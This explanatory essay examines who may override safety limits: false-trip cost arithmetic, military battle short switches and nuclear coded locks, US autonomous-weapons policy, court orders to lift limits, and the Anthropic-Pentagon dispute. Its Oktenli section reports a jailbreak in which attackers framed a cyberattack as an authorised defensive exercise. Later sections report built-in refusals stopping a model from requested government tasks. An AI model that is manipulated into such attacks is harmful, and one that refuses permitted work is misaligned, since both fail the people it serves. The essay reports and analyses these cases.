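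The bottom right case may be an argument for a new sensor, though it looks like the best argument for overrides. Ignoring every trip would cost 0.5 × 100, or 50 on average, while obeying every trip would cost 60, so the factory would be better off with no limit than with one it always obeyed. Letting officials override the limit lowers the cost to 38, but an engineer should also ask why half the trips are false.

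The top right case depends more on the officials' judgment. Ignoring every trip would cost 90, obeying every trip would cost 60, and letting the officials decide would cost 58.8. That is only 1.2 less than obeying every trip, and the gain would disappear if the officials made slightly more mistakes. If they overrode 20 per cent of real trips instead of 10 per cent, the cost would rise to 62.4 and banning overrides would be better.

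If L is greater than H, continuing is the better choice even when the danger is real. The left side of the inequality is then negative for any a above zero, so allowing overrides is always better as long as officials sometimes use them. Manufacturers who disabled the filter protection on fire engines relied on this reasoning. They only had to show that a ruined engine was a smaller loss than the people or buildings the crew might fail to save, even if the filter sensor was right.

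For the hot battery, either L or H could be greater. If the fire would at worst destroy an empty building and the hospital has no other power, L is greater than H. If the battery stands beside a block of flats, H could be much greater. WRS rejects this kind of comparison once a limit has tripped, so under its main rules the operator would have to leave the battery off in both cases.

The calculation fits the 737 MAX less well, because it assumes that obeying the limit does the same harm whether or not the danger is real. Letting MCAS push the nose down might have helped if the sensor was right, but it was fatal when the sensor was wrong. The case still shows what can happen when a designer overestimates b. Boeing counted on crews to recognise a false trip and deal with it quickly, and two crews could not.

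### Missing numbers

Writing a real rule from the inequality would require measured values for q, a and b. Diesel engines should be a good source for q, since there are millions of them and manufacturers keep warranty records. In February 2026, EPA ordered 14 large manufacturers to hand over data on failures of their exhaust-fluid systems. CDLLife's *EPA removes DEF sensor requirement in move to save truckers and farmers* (2026) quotes the agency's preliminary finding that sensor failures are a "significant source" of warranty claims and power cuts, but EPA gave no percentage. In August, Energy Marketers of America complained that the manufacturers' data were still not available for public comment.

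EPA cites a US Small Business Administration estimate that the sensor guidance would save Americans $13.79 billion a year. The estimate gives the cost of false trips but not their number, since a few very expensive breakdowns could produce the same total as many cheap ones. A count of broken sensors wouldn't be enough to calculate q either, because it would leave out the trips in which the tank really was empty.

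There is even less evidence about a, the rate at which people continue into real danger. Under EPA's proposal, this would be the share of drivers with an empty tank who keep driving. The agency drew on research into audible seat-belt reminders, but Energy Marketers of America argues that the comparison is poor. Fastening a belt costs nothing and protects the driver, whereas refilling a tank costs money and mostly protects other people. The federation also reports that EPA admitted it can't determine how the proposed sounds would change drivers' behaviour.

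That criticism applies beyond trucks. People are probably more willing to override a limit when someone else will suffer the harm. Pilots are on board the aircraft, so how often they override limits would be a poor guide to how often managers in a distant office would.

Even good records could make overrides look safer than they are. If someone restarts an overheated battery and no fire follows, the log may show a successful override of a false trip, although the cell was too hot and the operator was lucky. The Therac-25's operators had many such experiences with the proceed key. To measure a and b properly, someone has to inspect the machine after each trip and record whether the danger was real, whatever the outcome.

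### What the calculation leaves out

An average can hide an irreversible loss. With H at 100 and L at 10, a fatal accident would count the same as ten stoppages, which few people would accept. Raising H helps to some extent. With H at 10,000 and L, a and b unchanged, a ban would be better, by 9.99 to 7.92, even if 99 per cent of trips were false. But this works only if stopping the machine leads to nothing worse than lost money or time. If stopping could also kill someone, L has to rise too, and the result again depends on details such as how many people are at risk on each side.

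The calculation also covers only what happens after a trip, so it ignores how the limit changes what people do beforehand. For exhaust fluid, changing what drivers do is the limit's main purpose. A driver who knows that the truck will slow down fills the tank in time, and the engine never loses power. If drivers could override the power cut whenever they liked, more of them would probably let the tank run dry, and q would change along with the number of trips. This is a good reason to keep some penalty for an empty tank, but not for a random sensor failure, which the driver could not have prevented.

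The values of a and b can change over time too. If officials start approving restarts out of habit, much as the Therac-25's operators pressed their key, both rates approach 100 per cent, and the ban is then better whenever q × H is greater than L. A regulator who measured a and b in the first month could therefore approve a system of overrides that became harmful within a year.

False trips also lead people to change the limit. A ban on overrides makes false trips more damaging, which gives manufacturers a reason to fit better sensors, as Boeing did when it made MCAS compare two readings. Where overrides are easy, a bad sensor can stay in place for years because everyone has learned to work around it. But the cheapest way to reduce false trips is often to raise the threshold. This can improve q, because a larger share of the remaining trips will be real, even though the machine now keeps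 running through some dangers that would previously have stopped it. Those dangers don't affect q because it is calculated only from trips.

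## Should a military commander be able to override a safety limit?

Suppose a warship is tracking two incoming missiles when the cooling for its radar computer fails. The computer passes its temperature limit and is about to shut down, which would leave the ship unable to aim its defences. If it keeps running, it may burn out in 20 minutes, but by then the missiles will have hit or missed. Under the earlier calculation, the captain is weighing the loss of the ship and its crew against the loss of a computer, and should keep the computer running even though the temperature reading is accurate.

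Officers also object more broadly to a non-override clause because commanders answer for the mission and for the people they send on it, and much of their job is deciding which risks to accept. They can lawfully order a crew to hold a position that will probably cost some of them their lives, so it would be odd if they couldn't order the same crew to keep running an overheating engine. The engineer set the engine's limit years earlier, perhaps with peacetime in mind, and won't have to face the enemy or the inquiry afterwards. If the machine blocks the order, the designer's decision overrides the commander's, but the commander still takes the blame.

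Unlike a factory machine, a weapon faces an opponent who studies it. If smoke, heat or jamming can trigger a safety limit that nobody can override, the enemy may find it easier to trigger the limit than to destroy the weapon.

### Battle short

Armed forces accepted much of this argument for their own equipment long ago and fitted it with a "battle short" switch. The name comes from the practice of short-circuiting fuses before a fight so that a blown fuse couldn't stop the equipment. NATO's definition covers bypassing certain safety features, such as protection against overloaded circuits and overheating, so that a mission can finish without interruption.

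*Battle Short Mode of Operation*, from a manual for military electronics technicians, describes a switch that bypasses a computer's overtemperature interlocks and keeps the power on when a part has failed or the cooling is inadequate. According to the manual, the switch is usually needed only in battle. Some of the computers also have a horn that warns of overheating.

The switch doesn't remove every limit. *TM 9-6115-669-13&P*, a US Army manual for a generator that powers a radar system, lists what happens to each fault when battle short is on:

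| The generator keeps running despite | The generator still shuts down for |
|---|---|
| A battery-charging fault | Frequency too high or too low |
| An oil-pressure fault | Overload |
| An oil or cylinder-head temperature fault | A reserve-power fault |
| Voltage too high or too low | |
| An overheated generator | |

In the notation used earlier for Liu's rules, this is:

Generator runs ⟺ S₁ ∧ (S₂ ∨ B)

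S₁ is true when none of the faults in the right-hand column is present, S₂ is true when none of those in the left-hand column is present, and B is true when the switch is on. The crew can use the switch to override the faults on the left, but not those on the right. The designers had to choose which faults went in each column, so there are still three that the commander cannot override. The commander probably loses little by this, because an overloaded generator may soon stop supplying useful power anyway.

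According to *TM 9-6115-668-13*, another Army generator manual, the switch energises a heavy-duty relay called a contactor, which opens the circuits of several other relays so that they can't operate. The switch also turns on an indicator light and lets the crew start the engine while the mode is active. It can serve as a bypass or an override, depending on whether the crew turns it on before or after a fault. The light makes the crew less likely to forget that a bypass is on.

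According to the manual, one switch is in the generator's control cabinet and another is in the control station. Anyone at either place may be physically able to use the switch there, but the unit's orders determine who is allowed to. On a warship, the captain would normally decide.

Battle short is easiest to defend when the damage affects only the people who chose it, but sometimes it affects others. Aircraft bomb racks have interlocks that keep a bomb from coming loose, and one US military specification requires emergency jettison to work regardless of the interlocks' state. A pilot with a failing engine has good reason to drop the weight, but people on the ground share the risk.

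### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock on a nuclear weapon. The weapon cannot arm without the right code, and later types lock themselves after several wrong attempts. In 1960, members of Congress visiting Europe found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with little more than one American sentry to stop a pilot from taking off with them. President Kennedy ordered PALs for the weapons in Europe in June 1962.

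A permissive action link (PAL) is an interlock that checks for a valid code rather than a measured danger. A colonel with a bomb, an aircraft and a strong belief that the time has come to use the bomb still can't do so until someone higher up releases the code. By blocking the colonel's order, the PAL enforces the legal chain of command, which places the president above the colonel.

When a machine blocks a commander, the limit may reflect an engineer's private judgment, but it may also reflect an earlier decision by a more senior commander. That possibility weakens the complaint that designers are overruling commanders. Armies already set limits this way in writing. A general's rules of engagement bind a captain who thinks them too cautious, and their authority comes from the general rather than from whoever printed them.

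Nuclear weapons also contain limits that no code can lift. Many warheads have sensors that prevent arming until the weapon has gone through something like the acceleration of a launch. In simplified form:

Weapon arms ⟺ C ∧ E

C is a valid code and E is the expected physical environment. If a president sent the right code to a warhead in a storage bunker, it would not detonate, because E would be false. Of all military devices, the sensor that checks E is probably the closest to Liu's clause. Officers have little reason to object to it, since no commander would want a warhead to explode in storage.

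A battle short switch lets an order replace a missing condition, while a permissive action link (PAL) requires an order in addition to all the other conditions. Much of the argument about commanders and machines is about which of these two designs to use.

In war, a lock that requires a code from higher command can stop a loyal officer whose radio is broken as well as a rogue one. For decades the US Navy kept such locks, called permissive action links (PALs), off its submarine missiles, in large part because a crew cut off from shore after an attack might never receive the code. It relied instead on procedures that required several people aboard to act together.

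### What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

The main US policy on these questions is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that US policy doesn't prohibit such weapons, even lethal ones.

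The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), this means a person has to assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The weapon can then operate by itself, because the directive doesn't require manual control or a person "in the loop" for each attack.

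A second requirement is closer to a safety limit. The weapon must complete its attack within a time, an area and other constraints that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. Suppose a crew sends a drone to destroy radar trucks inside a five-kilometre square within half an hour, and one truck drives out of the square. The drone has to break off or ask:

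Attack continues ⟺ W ∨ I

W means that the attack is within its constraints, and I means that the operator has approved continuing. The attack may continue if either is true, so the operator can override the limit. The limit also doesn't undermine the commander's authority, because the commander's intentions set the square and the half hour. It only stops the weapon from exceeding its instructions without the operator's approval.

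In the directive, as in the US press rule, "override" can mean stopping the machine. Some autonomous weapons let a supervising operator "override operation of the weapon system", and the glossary definition is being able to intervene and terminate an engagement. A ban on overrides that used the word in this military sense would prevent the operator from making a weapon cease fire.

The directive also accepts trade-offs that Liu's rules exclude. It calls for designers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives. This expressly does not mean lowering risk as far as possible by never engaging a target.

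The directive gives field commanders less freedom than the chain-of-command objection suggests they need. They must use each weapon as its makers designed and tested it. They need approval from senior officials in Washington to modify a weapon to operate outside certain exempt uses, such as supervised defence of a manned base or ship against a sudden attack. Three of those officials must approve a non-exempt weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.

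In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. The waiver provision doesn't mention the requirements for human judgment or for ending an attack that exceeds its constraints, so those seem to still apply. But the senior reviewers also verify that the design can meet these requirements, and after a waiver they might never check. AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces a law that requires the secretary to give notice of waivers. Like the nuclear rule on departing from a licence, the law creates a record of the decision but doesn't require anyone else to agree to it.

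### The 2026 memorandum and the missing update

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the new version to ensure that the military adopts AI systems that respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". It also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year.

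Trump's national security AI memorandum expects machines to serve those in command. It calls for AI that is "steerable, and controllable", and holds commanders and agency heads accountable for protecting civil liberties when their organisations use it. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses a policy that places accountability inside the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

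The memorandum does not rule out fixed limits, for two reasons. First, it defines the chain of command as the line through which people exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective", which excludes unlawful orders. Second, it directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. A supplier's remote off switch would clearly violate this provision, which followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over use restrictions, but a temperature limit that the Army itself specified would not give the supplier that power. A limit that the supplier added without telling anyone would be harder to defend.

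A revised directive could tighten or loosen these rules. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, worried that a hasty update might shorten testing or limit the ability of commanders and operators to use their own judgment. His concern for both testing and human judgment complicates the idea that commanders and safeguards are on opposite sides.

By 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline, there was no public report that the update had appeared. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the secretary must tell the defence committees of any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public. The president's order also called for a classified annex.

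Other plans have moved faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new headquarters for drones and robots is supposed to begin operating by October 2027. The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the unpublished doctrine describes possible future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it. The doctrine also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This may be consistent with the doctrine, since the official was describing current practice rather than future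 systems.

Written safeguards also may not reliably reach the people building the systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Four said their project's requirements didn't match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The sample was small (ten of more than 300 projects), and some of the ten were at an early stage.

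### Oktenli's case for building authority in

Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, thinks the weakness is relying on policy at all. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he argues that Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but provides no mechanism to guarantee it.

He describes three ways a commander can lose control without anyone disobeying. A machine may finish an action before its human supervisor can react, which leaves the commander responsible for a decision they never made. A series of steps that each look harmless may add up to something destructive. And an enemy may use deceptive prompts to get an AI model past its restrictions. His example is a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group presented the operation to a model as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work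 of breaking into about 30 organisations.

Oktenli's remedy is to make the machine require the commander's authorisation. When the AI model tries to act, a separate mechanism outside the model would check whether it has permission. He would prefer to anchor this mechanism in hardware that the model doesn't control, so that persuading the model wouldn't bypass the check. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for authorisation and abort if none came.

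The amount of human approval would depend on the stakes. A drone could move or collect more sensor data without approval. A loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target, would need a person's explicit approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure. If the system detected signs that its inputs were unreliable, it would hand the decision to a human.

For serious actions this is a PAL's "and". It answers part of the chain-of-command objection very well, because the machine is holding out for the commander's decision instead of replacing it. It also shows how far Oktenli is from Liu, although both want a check outside the model that blocks by default. He makes authorisation necessary, while she denies that it is ever sufficient. A weapon could satisfy both of them:

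Weapon fires ⟺ A ∧ S

Oktenli's mechanism checks a commander's authorisation, but it could work without also requiring that every safety limit be satisfied. Without that requirement, if a commander knowingly approved an unlawful strike, the mechanism would confirm that the approval was genuine and let the weapon fire.

Oktenli doesn't fully address the drawbacks of defaulting to inaction. The Congressional Research Service gives the need to operate without reliable communications as a main reason for wanting lethal autonomous weapons. If a weapon aborts whenever approval fails to arrive, an enemy with a good jammer can stop every strike that needs approval. That may be acceptable for an attack, since the target will often still be there tomorrow, but it is much worse for the warship, because doing nothing about an incoming missile is also irreversible. His rule about stakes would need to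 consider what the machine is defending as well as what it might hit.

Oktenli's answer to the harmless-looking steps is also incomplete. Grading each action by its target helps if the last step touches something obviously important, but it doesn't show how the mechanism would recognise that forty minor moves were leading there. Placing the check outside the model doesn't help if both rely on the same misleading camera feed. He reports no trial of the design, so its value depends on engineering that has yet to be demonstrated.

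### Weapons that could refuse

Some people want a weapon that can refuse an order, as a soldier can. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, several American soldiers refused Lieutenant William Calley's orders to shoot unarmed villagers. Others obeyed, and hundreds of people died. A military appeals court later upheld Calley's murder conviction and rejected his defence that he too had been following orders.

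The refusals didn't prevent the massacre, but they were possible because Calley needed other people to shoot. If an officer could give the same order to a group of armed drones, nobody could refuse unless the designers had built in a way to do so. The same concern underlies the fear of AI-enabled coups.

It is hard to build a weapon that can recognise which orders it should refuse. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they can't read subtle signs of people's intentions. If that is right, a weapon may be as unreliable at detecting orders it should refuse as it is at determining when to fire. Human Rights Watch concludes that governments need a treaty to ban and regulate these weapons.

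A designer could make the weapon hold fire whenever there is doubt about the target. This rule would protect civilians from many mistakes, but an enemy could exploit it by hiding among civilians or painting a red cross on a truck. It would also work only for weapons that attack, because failing to intercept a missile could kill the civilians a defensive weapon is there to protect.

### Whose risk is the commander accepting?

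A commander should be able to override a limit that protects only the force's own equipment. If a captain burns out a computer to save the ship, nobody outside the force loses anything, and the captain knows far more about the incoming missiles than the designer did. A better design than a limit nobody can override is a battle short switch that keeps the equipment running through a stated list of faults and shows clearly when it is on.

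Risks to the crew are a harder case, but the objection mostly holds. Commanders can already lawfully order people into danger, and many of those dangers are much greater than a hot generator. The reason for an override should still be proportionate to the risk, so running the generator without protection to keep an exercise on schedule would be an abuse of the override.

The label "own equipment" can mislead, however. A naval reactor belongs to the navy, but its failure in a harbour could also endanger people in the town. A captain who overrides a safety limit there is accepting a risk on behalf of people who never joined the navy and can't be ordered to take it.

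When a safety limit protects civilians, the commander's responsibility tends to count against allowing an override. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. After the Second World War, a US military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who committed atrocities in the Philippines. The case remains controversial because it left unclear how much he knew. The doctrine fits machines awkwardly, since a weapon can't commit a crime. But it requires commanders to restrain the forces under them, which is a strong reason to give them a switch that stops a weapon and hardly any reason to give them one that makes a blocked weapon fire.

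A commander has no authority to order a deliberate attack on civilians. Such an attack is a war crime, and soldiers have a duty to refuse a plainly criminal order. A weapon that couldn't carry out the attack would therefore take away none of the commander's lawful authority. Punishing the commander afterwards would not help the people killed, even if he accepted sole responsibility.

Most real disputes would be less clear, because the law of war allows some attacks that harm civilians. It forbids those in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A hospital can lose its protection if fighters launch attacks from it, though normally only after a warning. No sensor measures military advantage, so a limit simple enough to enforce reliably will sometimes block a lawful strike.

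Suppose a drone can't release a weapon within 300 metres of a marked hospital, and a rocket crew sets up 200 metres from one and begins firing at a town. The commander may be right that destroying the launcher would save more civilians than it endangers, and that is a serious argument against the limit. But the limit binds only the drone, so the commander can still send an aircraft with a pilot, who can look at the hospital, judge the target and refuse if the order is criminal. The pilot will take longer to arrive and may be shot down, and more rockets will land in the meantime. A government that fits the 300-metre limit has to accept those losses to prevent strikes on hospitals.

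## Can a government or a court order a safety limit lifted?

Like the governor, a judge or minister who wants the hot battery restarted needs someone who can restart it. This is true even though statutes and court orders bind commanders too, so the law would seem to be the authority that should be able to override a trip, if any authority should.

The effect an order can have depends on what it requires people to do. A judge who wanted the hospital to have power might order the operator to lift the limit by turning an existing override key. If there is no key, she might order the manufacturer to build a means of lifting the limit, such as a key or software that skips the temperature check. Or she might order the owner to run the machine to supply the hospital, without specifying how or even mentioning the limit.

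When the key already exists, the only legal question is whether the judge has the power to make someone use it. The other two orders raise harder questions, and there are recent American examples of both.

### Apple and the locked iPhone

In December 2015 a married couple shot 14 people dead in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but couldn't open it. The phone imposed increasingly long delays after wrong passcodes and might erase its data after ten. This was a security limit, which protected information rather than people's bodies, but like a pressure switch it responded to something the device could measure.

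On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge, Sheri Pym, ordered Apple to help the FBI disable the erasure, remove the delays and enter guesses by computer. A four-digit passcode has 10,000 possibilities, and an iPhone takes about 80 milliseconds to check each one:

10,000 × 0.08 seconds = 800 seconds

Without the limits, the FBI could therefore have tried every four-digit code in under 14 minutes.

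Apple had no software that would do this, and estimated that six to ten employees would need two to four weeks to write it. The FBI couldn't use software of its own, because an iPhone accepts system software only if it carries Apple's digital signature.

The government relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders they need to carry out their other powers. In 1977 the Supreme Court had used it to make a telephone company help investigators record the numbers a suspect dialled. The justices considered how closely the company was connected to the matter, how heavy the burden was and whether the investigators needed the help. The Justice Department argued that a few weeks' work was a light burden for a company that regularly writes software. Apple replied that helping with existing equipment was very different from creating a tool to defeat its own protection, and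 that other investigators would want the tool too. The order confined the software to one phone, but Manhattan's district attorney said he had 175 locked phones that he wanted opened.

A magistrate judge in Brooklyn, James Orenstein, refused a similar request in a drug case two weeks after Pym's order. He reasoned that Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not done so, and that judges should not use an eighteenth-century statute to grant it. The FBI then got into the San Bernardino phone with outside help and dropped its request, so no appeals court settled the question.

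A legislature can decide in advance whether companies must be able to lift a safety limit. Since 1994, US law has required telephone companies to build networks that police can tap with a court's permission, although a company need not decrypt messages if it doesn't hold the key. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 goes further by letting ministers require a company to keep the ability to remove protection it has applied. In February 2025, after press reports of such an order, Apple stopped offering its strongest cloud encryption to new British customers, which suggests that a manufacturer may withdraw a product rather than weaken it.

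A government could likewise require an override key on every grid battery. Apple's worry about reuse applies here too, since software that skips one battery's temperature check would probably work on every battery of that model, and a thief could use it. Delay is a bigger problem. A court might have full power to order the software, but if writing it takes two weeks, the emergency that led to the order would probably be over before the limit could be lifted.

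### Ordering a power station to run

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US energy secretary order companies to generate or deliver electricity in an emergency, such as a sudden shortage. The secretary doesn't have to hold a hearing first. An order that may conflict with environmental law can last up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it.

For decades the Department of Energy used this power sparingly, mostly in storms and heatwaves. In May 2025, eight days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the department ordered it to stay available, and it kept renewing the order into 2026. It issued similar orders for other ageing plants in Pennsylvania, Washington State, Indiana and Colorado. During a winter storm in January 2026, it also let power stations in several regions exceed the pollution limits in their permits. Michigan and environmental groups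 challenged the Campbell orders, arguing that a planned closure was not an emergency.

These orders lift legal limits but not physical ones. Since 2015, a company that has to break an environmental rule to obey a section 202(c) order has not been liable for breaking it. Congress added this protection after companies that had obeyed earlier orders faced penalties and lawsuits over the resulting pollution. The protection covers only environmental law. If the secretary ordered the hot battery's owner to supply the hospital, the owner would have no similar protection from workplace-safety rules or a fire code, and the temperature limit would still shut the battery off.

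In one of the Colorado orders, issued on 30 December 2025, the department told the owners of Craig Unit 1, a coal unit due to close the next day, to keep it available. The unit had been out of action since a valve failed on 19 December, so in practice the order required the owners to repair it. A government can likewise order the owner of a tripped machine to cool the cells or replace the sensor, so that the machine can be reset without anyone overriding the safety limit.

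### When inability is an excuse

A person who disobeys a US court order can be held in contempt. Civil contempt uses fines or jail to make someone comply, so courts accept a present inability to comply as a defence. The Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Rylander* (1983) that the person raising this defence must produce evidence for it. The defence resembles NERC's exception for grid instructions that a company cannot physically carry out.

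The battery's operator might offer as evidence a controller that rejects the start command and a manual showing that he has no way around it. He would also have to show that he had made every reasonable effort to comply. If an electrician with a spare relay could reconnect the battery in ten minutes, the operator can't claim that compliance is impossible just because he can't start the battery himself. He might have a different defence if the order was unlawful or too dangerous, but the usual course is to ask the court to change the order before disobeying it.

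Courts are much less sympathetic to people who have arranged their own inability to comply. In *FTC v. Affordable Media* (1999), the Federal Trade Commission accused a couple of running a fraudulent investment scheme. The couple had put money in a Cook Islands trust, and when a US court ordered them to bring it back, the order counted as an "event of duress" under the terms of the trust. The foreign trustee removed them as co-trustees and refused to return the money. In effect, the trust protected the money with a limit that a court order could not lift. The appeal court upheld the finding of contempt because it did not believe the couple had really given up control. Another appeal court went further in *In re Lawrence* (2002), holding that a debtor, who spent more than six years in jail in total, could not rely on an impossibility he had created himself.

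A manufacturer that builds a limit nobody can lift has also made it impossible to obey an order to lift it, but for a different reason. People set up such trusts to defeat courts and creditors, whereas a battery needs a temperature limit whether or not a court is ever involved. Timing also matters, because an owner who fits a lock after hearing that an order is coming, or who destroys the only key, looks a lot like the debtor, while an operator who bought a standard battery five years earlier does not.

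Liu's wording may therefore cause trouble for companies that adopt it. She expressly states that a "legal mandate" does not change whether the machine may act. A lawyer could cite that phrase as evidence that the company meant to defeat court orders. The thermometer would block the restart just as well if the specification mentioned only temperature.

Even a good excuse for not complying may be temporary. An injunction ordinarily binds the parties to the case, their agents and people who act together with them, so an order against the operator might not bind the manufacturer. But the hospital could bring the manufacturer into the case and ask the court to order new software. Apple's case left open whether a court can make a company write such software.

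### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The best-known recent attempt by a government to have a supplier's restrictions removed involved an AI model rather than a machine. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the military allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

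That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible. The company also said removing the limits would contradict its values. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

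The argument about autonomous weapons is partly about physical safety, so better test results could in principle resolve it. But people object to mass surveillance mostly because of its purpose, and a more reliable model might make such surveillance worse.

The Pentagon held that the law and the chain of command determine what the military may do, and that suppliers should not add restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over his department. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also distrusted what Anthropic's model might produce. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job* that Michael didn't want a contractor to design weapons with a model whose makers were so attached to their own policy preferences.

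Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two restrictions. If so, Anthropic was proposing an emergency override under its own control, and it is easy to see why a military would refuse. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

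Another quarrel was over a military operation in which a contractor had used Claude. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative outlet RedState, reports that press accounts in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei told it that he had no objection.

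### From an ultimatum to two designations

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain defence work. He also warned that the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry to meet national needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

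That threat was the closest the dispute came to an order to lift a limit. The government never carried it out, so no court decided whether the Act authorizes such an order. The answer might have depended on how each restriction worked. Anthropic could have lifted a contractual restriction by signing a new contract. But Lin's account of the technology implies that Anthropic could have removed a refusal from the model only by training a new version, which would have made the order similar to the FBI's demand to Apple.

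Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic under two procurement laws, which is why there are two court cases. One law, section 3252 of the US Code's title on the armed forces, covers sensitive military information systems. The other, section 4713 of the title on public contracts, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

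### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no proper chance to respond beforehand. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) describes her other main ground, that the designation was arbitrary and exceeded the secretary's authority under section 3252.

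Lin found that once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or see what people asked it. A Pentagon memorandum had claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines, but the government no longer defended that claim by the time of the ruling. Lin called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit" that the company had no technical means to enforce.

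As a fallback, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly change a future model before delivering it. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each version first. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which was hard to reconcile with calling the company an unacceptable threat.

Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and did not rule that it had to accept the restrictions on Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had violated the separation of powers.

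### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under section 4713. In April it refused to suspend that designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic's Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military technology during an active conflict.

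On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), the case depended on the phrase "otherwise manipulate" in the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Katsas held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought the law concerned the company's actions rather than its motives.

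Katsas worried that Claude might stop working when soldiers needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes his concern that a "critical defense system" using the model might "fail to engage". He had some evidence, because built-in restrictions had already stopped Claude from doing tasks government users requested. Lin discussed one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but gave it less weight because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

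Henderson thought the majority had read the statute too broadly. Because "otherwise manipulate" comes right after "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read the whole phrase as covering hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that the majority's reading would force a contractor to accept the secretary's terms or risk being labelled a threat. She had said at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

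| | District court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
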